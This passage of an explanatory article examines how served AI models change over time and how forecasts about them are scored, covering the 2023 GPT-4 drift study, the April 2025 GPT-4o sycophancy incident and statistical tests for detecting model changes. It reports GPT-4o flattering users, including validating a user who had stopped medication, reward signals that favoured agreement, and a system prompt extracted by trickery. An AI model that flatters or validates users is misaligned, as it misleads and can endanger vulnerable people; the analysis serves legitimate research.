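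Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that even the long replies contained real reasoning. Asked about 19997, the March version correctly listed every prime up to the number's square root, then stated that none of them divides it, without doing any of the divisions. They said they would have accepted a list of remainders as evidence, and admitted that some replies fall in between. The revised study includes one such reply, from a second run with the same number, in which the March version wrote out an approximate quotient for each prime. The model's arithmetic was unreliable, though. In another reply it claimed that 4323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder, when 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323.

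They also criticized how the first draft scored code. It counted a program as a failure if the reply contained anything besides the program, and did not check whether the code was correct.

### What the researchers changed, and what survives

Chen and colleagues addressed both points in their August revision. They added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, which changed GPT-4's accuracy from 97.6 per cent in March and 2.4 per cent in June to 84.0 and 51.1 per cent. They also reported the code results with the extra text removed, and added four new tasks. Matei Zaharia, one of the three researchers, said they were not accusing OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose. OpenAI denied doing so, but acknowledged in a blog update on 20 July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most of its measures improved.

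The June results suggest that the fall from 84 to 51 per cent was not a lost skill, because the June version seems to have answered "composite" almost every time. It got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4 per cent, the same figure as in the first draft. A model that always answered "composite" would have scored 50 per cent overall.

The March figure can be taken apart in much the same way. If that version's 97.6 per cent on primes also carried over from the first draft, it got 488 primes right, which leaves 352 of the 500 composites, or about 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from everything between 1,000 and 20,000. There are 16,907 composites in that range, and 11,401 of them, about 67 per cent, end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score

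(500 + 0.67 × 500) / 1,000 ≈ 84 per cent

which is what GPT-4 scored in March. The match doesn't prove that the model worked this way. It would explain, however, how one snapshot could look competent in the revised study and hopeless in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which left such easy numbers out. Some of the published replies point the same way: the March version correctly rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as a multiple of 5.

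The happy-number result is harder to attribute to guessing. The answer is a count, and step-by-step prompting raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0 to 83.6 per cent, so the written steps were improving its answers. The June version mostly replied that the interval contained one happy number, and was right about a third of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay covers only the four tasks in the first draft, so it doesn't address this result. The June version's replies were about ten characters long, which shows that a standard prompt no longer produced the reasoning. A different prompt might still have done so.

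In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summed up their view that there was no evidence of a loss of capability, and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. The first claim holds, but the second goes a little further than their essay, which reports no prompt that restored the March version's performance. The study does show that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot on identical prompts.

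### Two labelled versions

OpenAI had dated both snapshots and offered them side by side, so developers could still request the March version. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much two versions with the same product name can differ. They did not follow a single snapshot through the spring to see whether it changed, so the study provides no evidence about silent updates, although other researchers sometimes cite it as though it did. Their results apply most directly to a forecaster who wrote "GPT-4" in March and a judge who tested the June version, or to a developer using an alias on the day OpenAI moved it.

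The results in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" are a poor guide to how much a typical update changes. The study used varied tasks that were easy to mark. It was designed to show that large drift exists on simple tasks, and the paper does not claim to cover ChatGPT's behaviour as a whole. It cites an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5 per cent.

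Openly labelled versions of models released after GPT-4 have also differed greatly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google served in turn under one preview name, would try to persuade somebody of a harmful idea. On some extreme topics, including physical violence, the June version tried about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. The researchers credit their own work with part of the improvement. If they are right, publishing a test of a model's behaviour can change the behaviour it measures.

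### Measurements under one name

More recent studies have put the same questions to one model name on two dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest, OpenAI's alias for the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT. It used a benchmark in which a second model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and a grader marks each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or feeding the delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. The benchmark's original run in mid-August 2025 found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the conversations in early October, they found about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The alias for GPT-4o gave roughly the same results on both dates, so a fault in the method is less likely to explain the reversal.

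Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the change precisely, but a reversal that large is hard to dismiss. Because the model name was an alias, the reversal may reflect a new snapshot.

The evidence on dated snapshots is mixed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) includes a check of gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 on 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026 and again in August. The pass-or-fail result was the same for 97.6 per cent of the tasks, and the average pass rate went from 0.93 to 0.92.

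*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found a change over a longer period. It asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 favoured graduates of elite universities. A year later, under the same identifier, it still favoured them, but the advantage was about four fifths as large and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. A prediction that the model would favour elite graduates would have come true on both dates, but a prediction about the size of the advantage might not have.

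A more surprising claim has much less evidence behind it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in which an effect that was strong in May 2026 had disappeared completely by June. The researchers checked that the protocol and model identifier were the same, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They had only eight runs on each date, but argue that this was enough because the effect was so large. That argument addresses sampling noise but doesn't rule out a fault in the test software, which would be an obvious possibility when all eight runs return exactly zero.

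The best candidate for a silent update comes from Huang (2026), *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang put moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using the identifier whose weights Anthropic promises not to change. The effect of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of phrasing a question as "approve" or "oppose" was −0.273 both times, so that measure alone would not have shown a change. Over the same period, the model began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care, and it stopped writing any reasoning when Huang requested a low level of it. Huang found no notice of a change and could not identify the cause. The halving rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but the refusals and the missing reasoning do not depend on that estimate.

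Huang also repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart, much as Chen and colleagues had done with GPT-3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6 per cent. Huang attributes Luna's figure to the model's ordinary variability. A change in 14 per cent of answers between two dates would therefore be strong evidence of drift in Sonnet 4.5 but normal for Luna.

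## How would a prediction about GPT-4o have been scored in late April 2025?

Huang found no notice of a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to infer it from the model's answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, several times in less than a week and afterwards published most of the dates, so it is possible to work out roughly what a judge would have recorded on each day. A forecaster who said on 23 April that GPT-4o would rarely praise a bad business idea would probably have been right that day, wrong on 26 and 27 April, and right again by 30 April.

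### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI published a short explanation of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April 2025, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

According to the fuller account, OpenAI began moving users to an updated GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) put the whole episode at about three and a half days.

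Users noticed the flattery at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

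OpenAI traces the behaviour to post-training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight developers give each one shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

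Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data increased the flattery further because users tend to reward agreement. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that tested the changes one by one. Lambert, working from OpenAI's description, found the explanation plausible because he thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to exploit whichever is easiest to satisfy.

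The system prompt at first seemed a possible cause, but OpenAI later confirmed that the suspicious line, which told the model to match the user's "vibe", was not to blame. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, saying that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Other observers told Willison that the "vibe" line was much older than the update.

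A judge needs to know whether the system prompt or the weights caused the flattery. If the prompt had been the cause, a test through the API, where developers write their own system prompt, would have shown nothing unusual. Because the weights had changed, an API test would have shown the flattery if and only if OpenAI had put the new weights there too.

### Why OpenAI's own tests missed it

Before launching an update, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. For the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the automated test results were good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery in particular, and none of the tests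 OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the automated test and A/B test results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe the same decision from the inside. Engineers made many candidate versions, and OpenAI tried the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on real users. The winner, known internally as HH, was the one that users preferred and were more likely to come back to each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate the user, but the usage figures prevailed. (Anthropic, they note, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.)

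The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and flattery often wins approval. The test also complicated the scoring of predictions, because a few users were already talking to HH or another version being tested before the rollout began.

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 25 April that the company had updated GPT-4o that day and improved its "intelligence and personality", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). In a release notes entry for the same date, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The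 entry has a date but no version, so the update counts as silent under the strict definition used for scoring. A forecaster who read the entry would also have had little reason to expect flattery.

The Sunday night edit to the system prompt was even less well documented. The release notes have no entry for it, although OpenAI listed a smaller prompt edit, concerning image generation, two weeks later. McLaughlin's post was the closest thing to a notice. The dates in the notes are also a day late, with the update listed under 25 April and its reversal under 29 April, when each had begun the day before. A judge who tested GPT-4o on the evening of 24 April and later looked up the update's date could have attributed the new model's answers to the old one.

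### What a tester could have met

Anyone who opened ChatGPT and selected GPT-4o during that week could have met one of six arrangements:

1. Until 24 April, the old version, apart from the few users in the A/B test.
2. On 24 and 25 April, a rollout mixture, in which some users had the old version and some the new.
3. From 25 April until late on the 27th, the new version with its original system prompt.
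4. From late on 27 April, the new version with the edited prompt.
5. On 28 and 29 April, a rollback mixture of the new version and the old.
6. From the end of the rollback, the old version again.

The last arrangement may have differed from the first, because OpenAI said that GPT-4o traffic was back on the previous version but not whether the previous system prompt had also returned. The available evidence suggests that the edited prompt stayed, although Willison's note describes the edit as a temporary workaround, which suggests that OpenAI would have removed it. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tricked the model into revealing its system prompt before and after the edit. The old text told the model to adapt to the user's tone, while the new text told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described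 the new text as the prompt that followed the rollback. The same wording appears in *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), a copy of the prompt that another user extracted on 6 May, a week after the rollback.

Extracted prompts are weak evidence, because a model can invent a plausible one. The user behind the 6 May copy had to ask several times and dismissed some replies as generic or simulated. But a model inventing its instructions would be unlikely to produce the same sentences that Pliny had obtained a week before. Most likely, users from 29 April had the old weights with the new prompt, a combination that ChatGPT had not offered before that week.

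Outsiders also disagreed about which old version had come back. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from the previous November. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March, known internally as GG. Their account is more credible, since it comes from people inside the company and fits the release notes, which record a new GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 27 March. They add that GG was one of the versions Altman meant when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept it to preserve the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. A prediction that GPT-4o would stop flattering people after the rollback could therefore have failed even though OpenAI did what it had announced.

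None of this was easy to check. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

A forecaster could not have avoided the confusion by naming a snapshot. When OpenAI released the March version, it said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the API within weeks. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, OpenAI had still not done so by August 2026, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 remained the most recent fixed snapshot. The April update had no public identifier either, and Lambert made up the name "GPT-4o-new" to write about it.

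OpenAI had pointed one alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, to the March version. Reports differ on whether it moved again in April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the alias continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model, while Neowin reported that developers could not yet reach the update through the API. A judge who used the alias on 26 April would have tested either the flattering model or its predecessor, with no simple way to tell which.

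### Two snapshots, two scores

Figures from the 2023 study of GPT-4 show how much such a mix-up can change a score. Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions, of which the March snapshot answered 21 and the June snapshot 5. A forecaster who had been 80 per cent confident that GPT-4 would answer fewer than 10 would have a Brier score of 0.64 on the March snapshot and 0.04 on the June one. At 95 per cent confidence, the scores would be about 0.90 and less than 0.01, while at 50 per cent they would be the same. Confusion about the version therefore harms confident forecasters most, including those with good grounds for their confidence.

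Knowing more about GPT-4 would not have solved the problem. Imagine a second forecaster who had tested both snapshots, and so knew both numbers, but did not know which snapshot the judge would use. If q is the probability that the judge uses the June version, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected score is lowest when p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). If the two snapshots are equally likely, the best forecast is 0.5, and its expected score is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about GPT-4 would get the same score by answering 0.5 to every question.

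In 2023 a forecaster could at least have avoided this by naming one of the two dated snapshots.

### How the result changes by the hour

During a rollout or a rollback, a provider serves two or more configurations at once. If the judge's requests are a random sample of all the traffic, the result to expect is a weighted average, as in the earlier example of misrouted Claude requests:

observed rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

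Here w is the share of traffic that goes to a configuration, r is the rate at which that configuration shows the behaviour, and the shares add up to 1.

OpenAI did not publish how often either version of GPT-4o flattered its users, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that a judge describes 100 bad business ideas to ChatGPT and counts how many it praises. The old version praises 10 per cent of them and the new version 40 per cent. When half the traffic has moved to the new version, the judge should expect

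0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 per cent

Neither version praises 25 per cent of the ideas. The figure describes a moment in the rollout.

Suppose a forecaster had given a probability of 0.8 that GPT-4o would praise fewer than 20 of the 100 ideas. The expected count reaches 20 when a third of the traffic has moved, since 10 + 30 × ⅓ = 20. The forecast probably comes true before that point and fails after it.

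The table shows how this forecast would score through the week. It assumes that the edited prompt lowered the new version's rate from 40 to 30 per cent, and that the restored version returned to 10. The edit is assumed to have helped only in part because OpenAI made it to reduce harm quickly while preparing the rollback, and The Decoder quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, as doubting that prompting can undo a tendency that fine-tuning has put into the weights. Each score assumes that the observed count matches the expected count.

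| When | What answers | Ideas praised, out of 100 (invented) | Fewer than 20? | Brier score of the 0.8 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old version | 10 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Rollout, a quarter done | Three quarters old, one quarter new | 17.5 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Rollout, half done | Half old, half new | 25 | No | 0.64 |
| 25 to 27 April | New version | 40 | No | 0.64 |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | New version, edited prompt | 30 | No | 0.64 |
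| Rollback, a quarter done | One quarter old, three quarters new | 25 | No | 0.64 |
| Rollback, three quarters done | Three quarters old, one quarter new | 15 | Yes | 0.04 |
| After the rollback | Old version, probably with the edited prompt | 10 | Yes | 0.04 |

If the rollback had started at noon on Monday and moved traffic at a steady pace for 24 hours, the expected count would have fallen to 20 by midnight. A judge who ran the test at 6 p.m. on Monday would have expected 25 and marked the forecast wrong, while one who ran it at 8 a.m. on Tuesday would have expected about 13 and marked it right.

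Spreading the questions over several days doesn't help. If a judge asked 25 questions on each of four days, and got the old version, the new version, the new version with the edited prompt and the restored version in turn, they would expect 22 or 23 flattering replies in total. The forecast would therefore fail, although it is true of the model that users had before and after the incident.

The rollback reached free accounts before paid ones. Altman posted on 29 April that it was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (the post appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025)). A judge with a free account that morning would have tested the restored version, while a judge with a paid account might still have been testing the flattering one. The two could have given opposite verdicts on the same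 forecast.

The formula gives the right average for all users, but a single judge may never see that average, as with Anthropic's sticky routing. In the example with half the traffic moved, if OpenAI assigns a version to each request separately, the judge's count will be near 25 and will fall below 20 only about one time in ten, by chance. If OpenAI assigns a version to each account, the judge will get either about 10 or about 40, and the forecast will come true roughly half the time. The average across users is 25 per cent in both cases. OpenAI did not explain which method it used on 24 and 25 April.

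OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. A judge who used an account with a long history might therefore have counted more praise than one who used a new account, even if both were talking to the same version.

### A bad forecast or a changed model?

Suppose the judge ran the test on Saturday 26 April and the forecaster scored 0.64. The forecaster may have misjudged GPT-4o all along, or may have judged the old version correctly before OpenAI replaced it. The score alone does not show which happened.

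The confusion can also reward forecasters who were wrong. Suppose a forecaster mistakenly believed that GPT-4o was already praising 40 per cent of bad ideas in early April, and so gave the claim a probability of only 0.2. On 26 April this forecaster would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, a good score, because the false belief about the old model happened to fit the new one.

A confident forecaster would have had good reasons. OpenAI had written in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had not predicted the result from its own tests either. It would be harsh to treat a failed forecast that weekend as a sign of ignorance about GPT-4o.

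Repeating the test on the earlier version could separate the two explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that over the weekend because the company offered no dated snapshot of the March model. A judge who had already run the same 100 questions before 24 April could at least have shown that the answers had changed.

OpenAI gave users even less information about a June 2025 update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. According to its release notes for 6 June, OpenAI was rolling back a snapshot deployed "less than a week" earlier because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The notes have no entry for the deployment, so users learned about the update from the rollback notice. Someone whose prediction about o4-mini had failed on 3 June could not have told from that notice whether the snapshot was already in service.

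It is possible to argue that the score of 0.64 was fair. The prediction was about what ChatGPT would do on 26 April, ChatGPT really did flatter people that day, and a good forecaster allows for the chance of an update. There is something to this, because the chance was not small. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between its launch in May 2024 and the beginning of May 2025, or about one every ten weeks. If updates arrive at random at that pace, the probability of at least one in any given month is about 35 per cent. A forecaster who was 95 per cent sure of the current model, and who treated an updated one as a coin toss, should have said

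0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

for a test a month away. That is very close to the 0.8 in the example.

The argument works if the aim is to find out who can predict what users of a product will experience. It works less well for finding out who understands how a model behaves, because the score also depends on the company's release schedule. A forecaster can study GPT-4o's answers closely and still not know when OpenAI will next change it. A test of how well forecasters understand a model's behaviour therefore needs to keep the model the same.

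### The excuse that only losers make

Forecasters whose predictions about GPT-4o failed in the last week of April 2025 could truthfully say that the judge had tested a different model from the one they had made predictions about. Those whose predictions succeeded had no reason to raise the issue. If judges accept this objection whenever a forecaster raises it, they will cancel failures and keep successes, which will make track records look better than they should.

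The effect is large enough to turn a poor record into a respectable one. Suppose that a forecaster makes ten predictions, each with a probability of 0.8, and that six of them come true. The average Brier score is

(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28

which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 0.5. The forecaster now argues that the model had changed in two of the four failures, and the judge agrees to drop them. The average becomes

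(6 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 8 = 0.19

The share of predictions that came true also rises from 60 to 75 per cent, so a forecaster who was plainly overconfident at 80 per cent now seems almost perfectly calibrated. The forecaster has not learned anything and need not have been dishonest, since both models may really have changed.

The models may well have changed in some of the successful cases too, and nobody checked. Suppose the model had changed before the test in five of the ten predictions, three of which came true and two of which failed. A judge who drops all five keeps three successes and two failures, and the average is again (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.28. Real cases will not divide so evenly. If updates tend to make predictions fail, dropping every affected case will improve the average, but legitimately, because it removes tests of the wrong model. The bias comes from looking for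 changes only after a failure, and settling the grounds for voiding a prediction before anyone knows the result prevents it.

A forecaster whose prediction about a popular chat product fails can nearly always blame a model change. The release notes list changes to GPT-4o on 29 January, 27 March, 25 April, 29 April and 12 May 2025. The longest gap is 57 days, so any two-month prediction window between 29 January and 12 May would have included at least one documented change. The notes omit the Sunday night prompt edit, which a determined forecaster could also have cited.

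Evidence that a model had changed sometimes appears only after a prediction has been scored. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and in doing so accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting, which gives the model longer to work on hard problems. OpenAI disclosed the mistake in its release notes for 4 February and said it had corrected it. Anyone who had wrongly predicted in January that the model would solve a certain problem on that setting now had a reason to ask for a new test, while anyone who had correctly predicted failure had no motive to raise the issue.

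## How can an outsider tell that a served model has changed?

OpenAI disclosed its mistake with the "Extended" setting 25 days after making it, and a provider may never disclose a smaller one. Judges who don't want to depend on release notes have to test the model themselves. They can run an identity test, which checks statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same served configuration, or a behaviour test, which measures how often the predicted behaviour occurs.

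Identity tests and behaviour tests can give different results. If a provider moves a model to new chips, an identity test may detect the change even though the model still refuses 84 of 100 lock-picking requests. If the provider instead tightens a filter that acts only on requests about crime, refusals may rise to 95 while an identity test with harmless prompts detects nothing. A behaviour test more closely measures what a forecaster predicted, but it needs many answers. Some identity tests are cheap enough that researchers run them every hour on nearly two hundred models.

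### How many prompts a behaviour test needs

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in reply to 5 per cent of prompts of a certain kind, and a judge wants to notice if a new version does so 10 per cent of the time. The judge gives each version n independent prompts. The n needed depends on the significance level, which is how often the test reports a change when nothing has changed, and on the power, which is how often it detects a real change of that size. Researchers often use the conventional values of 5 per cent for the significance level and 80 per cent for the power.

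The measured difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ varies by chance, with a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

To meet both conventions, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 3,136 × 0.1375 ≈ 431

The judge therefore needs about 430 prompts per version. With only 100, the test would miss a doubling of the harmful rate nearly three times in four. Telling a rate of 5 per cent from one of 7.5 per cent would take almost 1,500. Large changes need far fewer prompts. Detecting GPT-4's fall from answering 21 per cent of sensitive questions to answering 5 per cent takes about 65 per version, so the 100 that Chen, Zaharia and Zou used in 2023 were enough.

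The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases of the same question are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a behaviour test that accounts for this. For each trait, such as whether a model tries to expand its own resources, the test has 30 questions in six wordings each, and the statistics treat these as 30 pieces of evidence, not 180. The test also compares the versions question by question, which usually gives more precision for the same number of prompts. It could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the good answer, but only shifts of roughly 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. A set of 35 harmful requests, each asked in one wording, could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. A judge who checked lock-picking refusals with a list that short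 could easily miss a fall from 84 to 70 per cent.

The researcher also ran each version twice and compared the two runs, as Chen and colleagues had done with GPT-3.5. On the questions about self-interest, the runs typically differed by about 3 points. The test wrongly reported a difference for 2 of 40 configurations, as expected at a 5 per cent significance level.

In one case, the same study found that a well-designed behaviour test missed a large change. The researcher fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, as it does by default, its rate of good answers on self-interest was only 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. When the researcher switched reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Providers do adjust reasoning, as Anthropic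 did in Claude Code in March 2026, and a judge who had tested only the default setting would have had no warning that the model might behave worse with less reasoning.

### Daily benchmark trackers

An outsider can watch for changes by repeating a behaviour or capability test every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent tracker of this kind with a public dashboard. It has about 100 pass-or-fail tests, such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a cipher or planning a route on a transit map. A full run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. To save money, the researchers tested the most expensive models less often.

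Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score moved slightly from day to day, enough to change the rankings, but none showed a steady trend. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75 per cent, on the 26th, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had beaten it a few days earlier and did so again the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced on X that it had altered GPT-5.6 Sol since releasing it. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that such changes may explain why the model's performance seemed to worsen.

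The timing fits, but the evidence is weak. At 75 per cent accuracy on 105 tests, the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points. The real figure is probably smaller, because the same tests are used each day and a model passes or fails many of them every time. The paper does not report repeated runs on the same day. GardenBench also marks answers by exact text match, so a change in punctuation could look like a loss of ability, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023.

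Cost is the other difficulty. An earlier tracker, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Identity tests can be much cheaper because they only need answers that would differ if the model had changed, even if those answers measure nothing else useful about it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

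*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of answers from a trusted reference with a set from the model under test to check whether both could have come from the same source. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run a copy as the reference. For a closed model, the reference has to be answers that somebody saved from the same API before the change.

For each prompt, the tester takes every pair of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same character. Averaging these counts gives a measure of how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets, and the test combines them into a distance:

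distance = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If sets A and B come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. As a simplified example, suppose that every answer is one word, and that two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model behind A says "Sorry" 73 per cent of the time and "Sure" 27 per cent, while the model behind B says each half the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61, two from B with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.61 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.11.

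Two samples from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, and a permutation test is one way to estimate how much. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this many times. If only 1 per cent of the splits give a distance at least as large as the distance between the original samples, those samples probably have different sources.

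In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test detected changes such as coarser rounding of the weights and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, with a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected a model fine-tuned briefly on computer code more than half the time, though none of the prompts concerned code. Retraining a model for one purpose evidently changes its other answers too, so a tester doesn't have to guess which behaviour a provider has altered.

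Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one company's hosted version of one model. All 31 served Llama models, whose weights Meta has published, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. They counted an endpoint as a failure only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, and the most expensive single audit cost $0.93.

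Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. When asked to continue a paragraph about a book, the original gave different publishers and dates, while all three published samples from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year. A lower temperature would produce such repetition, but the audit could not establish the cause. At the time, only Fireworks AI and Together AI disclosed optimisations that could change a model's answers. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says he did the work in his Stanford role and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

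A failed identity test gives limited information about how much a model's behaviour has changed. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between the output texts of pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy. The distance accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy difference. Some pairs produced very different text but were almost equally accurate, often because both got nearly every problem wrong in different ways.

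### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A sampled answer shows only which tokens the software drew. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A token that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative ones. Log-probabilities give a tester far more information than the drawn tokens alone, but they vary slightly between identical requests, so checking whether they are equal isn't enough to detect a change in the model.

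Timothée Chauvin and three co-authors deal with the fluctuation by averaging. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* has five steps:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request several times, and do the same on a later date.
3. For each date, calculate the average log-probability of each token. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
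4. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to see how often a random shuffle of the responses gives a result at least as large.

In the earlier example, the model opened with "Sorry" 73 per cent of the time and "Sure" 27 per cent, which gives log-probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31. If an update moves the probabilities to 70 and 30 per cent, the log-probabilities become −0.36 and −1.20, and the result of step 4 is (0.05 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.08. If the log-probabilities fluctuate by much less than 0.08 between requests, a few dozen responses are enough to detect the update. Someone who could only count "Sorry" and "Sure" would need about 3,500 answers on each date, by the formula for behaviour tests.

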